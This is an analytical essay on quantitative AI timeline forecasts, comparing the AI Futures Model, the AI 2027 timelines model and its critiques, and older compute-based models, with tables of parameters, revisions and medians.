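Taste alone would produce ever-faster doublings on Halstead's and Kokotajlo's figures but not quite on Lifland's, and the difference rests on very little data. The December estimates of how fast taste improves were based on how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland raised his estimate after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, which tests AIs' research taste. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but the tasks had checkable answers, and AIs usually do best on such tasks.

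There is even less evidence about taste beyond the human range. Under the December settings, an AI three times as far above the median researcher as the best human is would get about 51 times (3.7³) as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The group surveyed 12 people to check the shape of the curve, but the respondents could only compare human researchers with one another. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which eventually slows progress.

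The model's conversion from AI research ability to general ability is also weak, and the AI Futures Project calls it very rough. The model counts an AI as Top-Expert-Dominating (TED-AI) if it could automate 95% of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats general expertise as one more milestone of AI research, while many people with later forecasts expect the difficulty to come from other things, such as collecting data from other fields. If they are right, the model could be accurate about AI research and still predict TED-AI years too early.

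### From one run to a distribution

Each run of the simulation gives one date. To get a distribution, the computer draws a value for each uncertain parameter from the forecaster's range, runs the model into the 2050s and beyond, and repeats this many times. Lifland's adjusted distribution in December 2025 was wide, with a 10% chance of the Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

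Some of the draws are correlated, because the forecasters specified that when AI improves quickly at coding, it tends to improve quickly at research taste too. As a result, runs with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs. In 35% of the runs that reached a slightly stronger coding milestone in 2027, each doubling took at least 30% less time than the one before, twice the share in all runs. Kokotajlo isn't sure this relationship is right. He suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast if automation comes late, because so many chips will have piled up by then.

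The model's output is easy to misread. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with a new run that used median parameters, and reported the difference as a change of mind. The newspapers also mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. A run with every parameter at its median may not match the median of all the runs, because the parameters interact. In August 2026, the single run on the model's website put the Superhuman AI Researcher in June 2028, while the median of Kokotajlo's runs with the same coding-uplift method was November 2028.

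### What the detail adds

A detailed model lets a forecaster assume slower growth in the inputs without guessing how the whole trend would respond. When the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, projecting slower growth in compute and staff delayed the forecast date for automated coding by about a year. Adding experiment compute as a separate input delayed it by about another year.

The model can also simulate a policy that reduces the supply of compute. The three-parameter uplift model can't do this, since it has no term for compute. In the hand calculation with a middle value of 20, cutting experiment compute to a tenth slows experiments 2.7-fold while humans do the coding, 3-fold once coding is 10 times as fast, and 4.5-fold if coding labour is unlimited. So a limit on chips would slow research most after AI had taken over the coding.

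That calculation covers only experiments, but a real cut would also shrink training runs. Since August 2026 the model has simulated the leading AI's training run explicitly. The group added this feature while working on Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI development.

### One parameter and two decades

The December version predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon. The forecasters chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need and how much effective compute each further doubling of the horizon would take. The second choice strongly affects the forecast. In his February note for METR, Thomas Kwa found that changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

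A hand calculation shows why. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about one hour at 80% reliability. The table gives the total progress needed from there, as a multiple of what the first doubling takes:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | To reach one work-year | To reach 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% easier | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| 5% easier | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| Equally hard | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| 5% harder | 14.2 | 27.9 |

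If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, reaching 125 work-years takes 3.2 years when each doubling is 10% easier than the last and 6.7 years when all are equally hard. The full model produces a much wider spread because growth in compute and staff slows after the late 2020s. Any progress still needed by then takes longer, so a small difference in difficulty can change the arrival date by many years.

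The parameter also affects takeoff. In one set of runs, changing it from 10% easier to equally hard increased the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, probably because takeoff then starts later, when compute is growing more slowly.

Faster recent progress has made it matter a bit less whether doublings are assumed to be equally hard. With Kokotajlo's December settings, that assumption delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the predicted date was 2030.

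### Three anchors

The AI Futures Project was unhappy with this dependence on time horizons, so in August 2026 it added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It calls the three methods anchors.

- The time-horizon anchor works as before.
- The revenue anchor extends the revenue trend to the level the forecaster expects when coding becomes automatic.
- The uplift anchor uses the present coding uplift and how fast it is growing. These determine how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, and the model then calculates when AI could do all of them.

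Each forecaster assigns weights to the three anchors, which are then mixed to produce the final distribution. Kokotajlo gave the uplift anchor a weight of 49.9%, according to figures a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's update. Using that anchor alone, his median for the Automated Coder was October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

Commenters doubted both new anchors. One argued that much of 2026's AI revenue came from trial projects and from computing deals financed by the sellers, so revenue could keep rising even if AI's abilities didn't improve. Another pointed out that no amount of uplift proves that AI can work without programmers, because a programmer who is 20 times as fast may still be indispensable. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how much remains. That seems fair as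 long as the remaining tasks resemble the ones AI already does. If a few tasks turn out to be far harder than the rest, uplift could rise well above 20 before a company would give up its programmers.

For each forecaster, the three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement would be more reassuring if the anchors were more independent. All three use the same assumptions about compute, staff and algorithmic progress, and differ only in how they set the level of ability that counts as an Automated Coder. So if the company gets fewer chips than the forecasters expect, all three dates will be too early.

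The forecasters also choose the thresholds, and their general impressions of AI can affect every threshold. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A forecaster who is similarly impressed might also lower the uplift or revenue he requires, and all three dates would then move earlier together without any new evidence about the thresholds.

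Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart in April, and the new anchors didn't bring their forecasts together. This also suggests that the anchors aren't strong independent evidence, since two people who used all three should otherwise have ended up closer to each other.

### How the forecasts have changed

The medians below separate what the model calculated from what the forecasters believed after adjusting it.

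| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Kind of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Model | Late 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Adjusted | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Model and adjusted | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Adjusted | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Adjusted | Mid-2028 |
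| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Model, uplift anchor only | October 2027 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Adjusted | December 2028 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | Superhuman AI Researcher | Model, keeping only runs that match recent data | February 2027 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | Superhuman AI Researcher | Adjusted | During 2027 |

The adjustments can be as large as the differences between models. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model did, and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. He shortened the gap between the two by about three years because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

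Halstead adjusted the August results differently. The model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which seemed overconfident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He also put a random upper limit on the length of takeoff in most runs, to allow for faster chip production. In a quarter of runs he set a minimum of six months, in case some steps in research can't be hurried.

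Adjusting each milestone by hand can also produce inconsistent forecasts. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's adjusted August medians put TED-AI in November 2028, a month before the Superhuman AI Researcher. TED-AI matches top experts at nearly everything, so it should already be able to do AI research.

The April changes came mainly from data on time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's new task set and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. In August the method changed a lot, but the dates moved only slightly earlier.

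Over a longer period, the forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for general human-level AI was 2027 in January 2025, December 2030 a year later, and November 2028 in August 2026. Shifts of two to four years within about a year suggest that a new median is accurate to within a few years at best, even when it is given to the month.

### When the data surprised the model

The biggest change came in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to derive their AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

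They kept the model as it was and discarded every run that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to match an estimate of 1.2, the date was later, because the growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the runs that had passed the first test.

Their simpler methods gave later dates than February:

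| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

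The difference arises partly because the full model includes further speed-ups from automation, and partly because the surviving runs typically assume that AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. P-Zero's results support that assumption for checkable tasks, but METR's finding that AIs were still weak at open-ended research counts against it.

One reason to distrust the February date is that it depends on parameter values the forecasters had considered unlikely. The surviving runs come from the edges of the forecasters' ranges, which were mostly guesses.

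The method also treats 1.7 as exact, even though METR's range for Anthropic's total acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused about 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution was between 1.2 and 2.4 times. A forecaster who had thought a figure of 1.7 or more was less than 4% likely should settle somewhat below 1.7 after seeing such an imprecise measurement. Runs with less acceleration would then stay in the sample and make the date later. Tadepalli adds that growth in experimental compute probably explains some of what METR saw, which would lower AI's share further.

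The group reached no firm conclusion about why its model had been wrong, but the reason matters a good deal for the forecast. If the forecasters underestimated how much faster coding helps research, they should change the link between coding and experiments. If AI's taste improved sooner than they thought, they should also expect a faster takeoff. Davidson treats these as separate questions, and finds METR's report strong evidence that AI research will be automated sooner but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. In the AI Futures Model, the two tend to go together because its forecasters assumed that fast improvement in coding goes with fast improvement in taste.

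### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

The AI Futures Model leaves out some feedback that two older models include. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both cover hardware and software research. They split this research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. In both models, chips and algorithms improve faster as AI automates more tasks. GATE also simulates AI's effect on the wider economy, which in turn affects how fast AI improves.

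Hardware research and economic growth probably matter most if software progress can't sustain itself. In the AI Futures Model, a company would then have to wait for compute to grow along a path the forecasters fixed in advance. In GATE, AI can speed up that growth. Lifland expects that adding this effect to his model would make superintelligence more likely within three years of the Automated Coder, even without a taste-only singularity.

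The older models are weaker where the AI Futures Model is strongest. Neither models research taste as a separate skill. Both simulate progress after AI research is fully automated, but according to the AI Futures Project, neither model's creators claim it is meant to do this well. Both also estimate how much training compute human-level AI needs by comparing it with the human brain, as Cotra's 2020 report did, while the AI Futures Project uses trends in what AIs can do.

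With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same equations give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, around a decade earlier. GATE's median settings give 2034.

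## Choosing between a simple and a detailed model

The Full Takeoff Model's date moved because of new data, but changing only a model's equations can also move its forecast by years. Forecasters therefore have to justify the mechanisms they include as well as the numbers they choose.

### The case for simple models

A model with fewer parameters requires fewer guesses, and other people can check those guesses. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the three-parameter uplift model, and someone who disagrees with the date it predicts has only three numbers to dispute. With 33 parameters, two forecasters may have to run the model many times before they find out which assumption they disagree about.

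Mistakes are also easier to find in a short calculation. If an error in a one-line formula shifts the predicted date by a year, someone who redoes the calculation will notice. The same error in a long simulation can still produce a plausible date, and few readers will check the code.

Detailed models can also overfit. A formula with enough adjustable numbers (parameters) can match the random noise in past data along with the trend, and it then forecasts badly. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, raises this problem among other complaints in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). titotal counts about nine parameters in the simpler of the two models behind *AI 2027*, while METR's chart of time horizons had 11 data points at the time.

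Timeline modellers set most of their parameters by judgement. Someone who can adjust nine parameters, or 33, can reach almost any date with values that each look reasonable, and may drift towards the date they already expected. "Overfitting" isn't quite the right word for this danger, because most of the parameters aren't fitted to data.

### Evidence from forecasting research

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple Versus Complex Forecasting*, reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers in other fields. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average. They called a method simple if the people using a forecast can easily understand how the forecaster made it, which is not quite the same as having few parameters.

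The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since 1982, give a more mixed picture. Contestants forecast the same business and economic data, and the organisers compare the forecasts with values they held back. Up to the third competition, in 2000, sophisticated methods did not reliably beat simple ones. In the fourth, held in 2018, a method that combined a neural network with a standard smoothing formula beat the organisers' average of simple methods by nearly 10%. In the fifth, which used Walmart's sales figures, machine-learning methods won by a wider margin.

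The later winners had tens of thousands of related series to learn from and held-out data to test on. A timeline modeller has only one history of AI and no past intelligence explosion to test a model on. This is a strong reason not to fit many parameters to a capability trend.

The results of forecasting competitions count less against adding causes to a model. Most contestants had little to go on except past values, whereas someone forecasting AI knows that computing power can't keep tripling every year. The simple methods that won the early competitions can also mislead. One of the stronger ones assumes that growth gradually levels off, so in early 2025 it would have predicted slower growth in time horizons, but growth sped up.

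### The case for detail

If a model leaves out a factor such as chip supply, the forecast still depends on an unstated assumption about it. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agrees that simpler models are better, other things being equal. But its forecasters would adjust for many of the factors a simpler model leaves out anyway, and they think doing so inside the model is more transparent.

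A smaller model can also look more certain than it should. Suppose the wait for a milestone is the product of several independent factors, and the forecaster knows each one to within a factor of 1.5. The wait is then uncertain by a factor of about 2 with three factors and about 4 with twelve. Fixing nine of the twelve at their best guesses narrows the range without adding any knowledge. Combining factors helps only if someone can measure the combination directly, as METR does when it measures a doubling time without separating its causes.

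A detailed model is most useful when the causes of a trend are about to change. For example, past data contain very little evidence about the effect of AI speeding up its own research, because that effect used to be weak. The AI Futures Project collected six people's estimates of how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress in early 2025, and the combined estimate was a factor of 1.09. A speed-up of that size shortens a 4.5-month doubling time by 11 days at most, which is much less than the spread in estimates of the doubling time, from 3.5 to 7 months. A curve fitted to those data therefore could not show what a speed-up by a factor of 8 would do.

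Nobody can check the added detail against history. Thomas Kwa wanted to test his eight-parameter model on data from before 2026, but he concludes in his note for METR that this probably isn't feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. Forecasters who include the feedback from AI speeding up its own research therefore have to guess its strength, but leaving it out will probably make their forecasts for the 2030s wrong.

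### The model behind *AI 2027*

These arguments intensified over the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used it to predict when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

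The simpler model extended METR's trend in the time horizon of AIs, the length of tasks they can complete, at 80% reliability. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 work-years, and Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 work-months would be enough. Each gave a 40% to 45% chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a similar chance that doubling times would stay the same, and a 10% chance that they would get longer. The model then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AIs than they have released.

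Finally, the model included feedback, with AI speeding up algorithmic progress. On Lifland's figures, this speed-up rose from a factor of about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder milestone, while the contribution from computing power stayed fixed.

The more detailed method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between such tests and real work. These are their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column comes from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

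| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The resulting median dates were:

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
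|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | Not used |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjusting for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Changing the method moved Lifland's median by 16 months, from August 2027 to December 2028, while the detailed method's median varied by up to five years depending on who made the guesses. Dividing the problem into seven gaps showed where the forecasters disagreed, mainly over large codebases, work without ready-made tests and unknown obstacles, but didn't bring their forecasts closer together. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz kept to a median of 2033.

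### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the time needed for n doublings is:

Time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. This table gives the time to reach 10 work-years from different starting points, before any feedback:

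| Starting horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Lowering the starting value by a factor of 60 billion delays the date by 13 years on the exponential curve but only eight months on the superexponential one. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

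Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a one-second horizon should be on an earlier, slower part of the same curve. That answers the nanosecond test, but on the superexponential curve, what a superhuman coder has to be able to do has almost no effect on the forecast, even though it is one of the things forecasters disagree about most. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months on the exponential curve and less than eight on the superexponential one.

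The forecasters expected doublings to get shorter for two reasons. They argue that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argue that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many unrelated pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 may require only slightly better planning. titotal doubts this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

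Neither side has data on AIs doing year-long tasks. Even if the forecasters are right about the general shape, their argument doesn't lead to a figure of 10%. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland calls the original choice of 10% crude and says the model included no uncertainty about it. He later estimated the difficulty of various jumps without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks suggested that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. He now thinks the original model should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, so on this point titotal's critique had the opposite effect on him from the one intended.

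### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the simulation into the past. A model that describes how AI progress speeds up should roughly reproduce the progress that has already happened, and this one didn't. It implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI assistance, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. For some earlier dates the speed-up fell below 1, as if having AI had made research slower than having none.

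The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between today's speed-up and the superhuman coder's. Lifland had meant to interpolate AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1. The code interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two formulas give:

Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Actual: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The mistake made AI's help in the middle of the simulation far too large and brought the median date forward by about nine months. The error was visible only in the impossible values for the past, not in the forecast itself.

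With the error, the exponential curve matched past time horizons tolerably and the superexponential one matched them badly. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted better. A rough check by hand supports this. By METR's figures, the 80% horizon took a little under five years to grow from 2 seconds with GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 minutes in early 2025. The superexponential curve implies 5.7 years for that growth, and an exponential with 4.5-month doublings implies 3.3.

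The AI Futures Project admits that the better fit was partly luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. It also puts little weight on the early data and doubts that GPT-3's 2-second horizon means much. Discounting this data is reasonable, but it also makes the good fit weaker evidence for the superexponential curve.

### Other curves and other inputs

Even a good fit wouldn't settle which curve to use. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and could see almost no difference between them over the past. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other has reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust:

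| Curve | Reaches 1.5 work-months | Reaches 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with feedback | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
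| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of them. The two fastest have already failed for public models, whose longest measured horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours even at 50% reliability. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited the group's own blog. The remaining disagreement is over what to do next. titotal declines to offer a replacement model, while the forecasters think a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

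The detailed method had a different weakness. Its description included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which put human-level results between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters entered themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters replied that they had published those dates and their reasons for departing from the curve, but agreed that they should have explained this more clearly.

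Setting the highest possible score probably required judgement. When titotal let the data determine it, the fitted curve implied that AI had almost reached it. The best AI was then scoring about 0.6, and a tenth of human attempts had scored above 1.22, so the true ceiling was higher than the curve implied. The extra step still added less evidence than it appeared to, because a reader could easily mistake the fitted curve for an input to the forecast.

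One commenter on the exchange argued that a forecaster who picks the curve and sets its most sensitive parameters by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand. Another thought such a model was useful for checking that a forecaster's wider views don't contradict reasonable assumptions, but shouldn't be treated as the source of those views. The second position fits this model better, because working through the calculation changed its authors' minds.

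### How far the corrections moved the date

In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods after suggestions from Peter Johnson, another outside critic. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists the effect of each change on his median:

| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmark and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
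| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Larger starting share for software | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New path for staff growth | No change | 4 months later |
| New path for computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The largest change corrected a conceptual mistake. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland points out that even an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limit.

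The corrections, including the one for the interpolation error, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and called revisions of this size normal for such a young field. Even if they are, readers in April 2025 had no way of knowing that the headline probability was nearly twice what the corrected model would give.

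The replacement model in December 2025 moved the date again. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Reason | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
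| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the total came from AI's time horizon growing more slowly than the old model predicted. The rest came from changes to the equations and new judgements about their inputs. The group says that improving the model changed its views more than the new evidence did.

The change from the old time-horizon method to the new model should limit anyone's trust in a single model, however carefully its authors describe their uncertainty. The old method gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by August 2027, while the new model gave 9%. The old method's 80% range, from 2025 to 2039, included the new median, but it covered errors in the inputs and left out the chance that an equation was wrong. Someone using the old median or the probability for a particular year would have been relying on equations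 that were abandoned within eight months.

Evidence has mattered more since then. In April 2026, new time-horizon data helped move the AI Futures Project's dates earlier, and in November METR's assessment of Anthropic moved them again. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, which it places after the superhuman coder, to arrive during 2027. If that happens, the faulty model of April 2025 will have given a better date than its corrected successor, because its mistakes happened to offset unforeseen progress.

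### Working rules

A modeller can find the most important guesses by varying one parameter at a time. With Lifland's other original values and no feedback, the wait for a 10-year horizon is 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if it is 10% shorter and 28 months if it is 15% shorter. But when he replaced the fixed 10% with a range, his median moved by only one month, because early and late results largely cancelled out. The modeller therefore needs to compare the whole spread of dates, since a parameter can change the spread a lot while barely moving the median.

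Varying one parameter at a time also misses interactions between parameters. The required horizon matters nearly four times as much on the exponential curve as on the superexponential one, so someone who tested it only on the superexponential curve would conclude it was unimportant. After testing each parameter alone, it is worth varying the two or three most influential ones together.

Removing a whole mechanism tests a model's structure. Without feedback, the median in Lifland's original benchmark-and-gaps model was four years later, although the most likely date hardly moved. The forecast therefore depended heavily on feedback, and that part of the model later turned out to contain both the interpolation error and the mistake about diminishing returns. In Kwa's model, freezing AI's help at its starting level delays the date by only about nine months. If the same mechanism has such different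 effects in two models, its equation deserves more attention than the other parameters.

Comparing models helps only if one could be wrong without the other. Both methods in *Timelines Forecast* used the same calculation for extending time horizons and the same feedback code, so the interpolation error affected both. Kwa's model is a better comparison because it leaves out time horizons and research taste. Kwa concludes from it that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But he took his long-run path for computing power from the AI Futures Model, so both models could still be wrong about chips in the same way.

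When a simple and a detailed model agree, the simple one is usually better for explaining and debating the date. Lifland and colleagues present their three-parameter uplift model for this reason, and say its results are similar to the full model's. With Daniel Kokotajlo's values, the simple model gives spring 2028 for the Automated Coder and the full model gives October 2027. This difference of about half a year is small compared with the uncertainty in today's coding uplift. The full model is still needed for questions about limits on chips.

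The last step is to adjust the result for undiscovered errors. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance of a milestone by some date. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model has a serious structural fault, and would put the chance of the milestone at 20% if it did. The combined forecast is ⅔ × 55% + ⅓ × 20%, or about 43%. The one-in-three and 20% figures are guesses, but a forecaster who publishes 55% unchanged is in effect guessing that the chance of a serious fault is zero.

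In April 2025, Lifland set his own median at 2030, later than the December 2028 given by his preferred model, to allow for unknown errors. He was later glad he did, and he still adjusts towards later dates, though by less now that more people have tested the model. But the events of 2026 moved the forecasts earlier, so forecasters who allow for unknown errors should widen their range in both directions, even if they have a reason to move the median in only one.

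## Checking forecasts against what happened

Forecasters can start testing a forecast for 2030 before 2030. They can commit to predictions for earlier dates, or compare the speed of real progress with the speed the forecast assumed. They can also backtest the method, which means running it on old data to see whether it would have predicted what came next.

In its April 2026 analysis of capability trends, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results available up to a cutoff date and measured each curve's error on results from the following six months. It then added one more result to the data and repeated the test. A curve that follows noise does badly on this test because it is scored on results that were not used to fit it.

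Forecasters can learn little about automated research from backtests, because AI did so little research before 2025. They can still backtest inputs such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and errors in those inputs have been large enough to ruin a forecast on their own.

### Turning a distant date into earlier predictions

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, counts this prediction as false if, by July 2027, AI is obviously unable to automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

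To get earlier tests, the post works backwards from an AI that finishes training in March 2027, compressing the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of its original time:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of task AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully or almost fully automated | |

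The forecasts of how long a task AI could complete were far too optimistic. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. In November, METR's longest time horizon for a public model was 27 hours, but the post suggests halving METR's figures because work inside a company is messier.

At first, the estimated speed-ups were much closer to Anthropic's prediction than task lengths were. Greenblatt put the speed-up of research engineering at 1.75 times in April, and Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter was 2.5 times. Someone tracking only speed-ups might have thought until summer that the prediction was on course, but would have rejected it by June if they had tracked only task length.

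Redwood Research's post put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, largely because the trend in time horizons pointed to only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Public models passed that figure too, so progress on METR's tasks was faster than this sceptical forecast but slower than Anthropic's prediction required.

### Forecasts based on the brain

The oldest quantitative method is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and predict when computers will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what most people at the time would probably have said.

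That verdict assumes human-level AI is close. If it arrives in 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's August median, Kurzweil and Legg were about right nearly 30 years in advance. Moravec's 1988 forecast was 18 years too early, and his 1999 forecast was 12 years too late. People also tend to remember old forecasts that still look plausible, so these three may make the method look more accurate than it is.

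Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain, and gave a median forecast of 2050. Cotra combined several guesses about the computing required. One was 10⁴⁵ operations, based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history, while training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³. Critics attacked these guesses, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

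The growth rates did much more damage. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's data, and most of his criticisms apply to Cotra's report too. The compute figure for Cotra and Davidson below is worked out from the other two in its column:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
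| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

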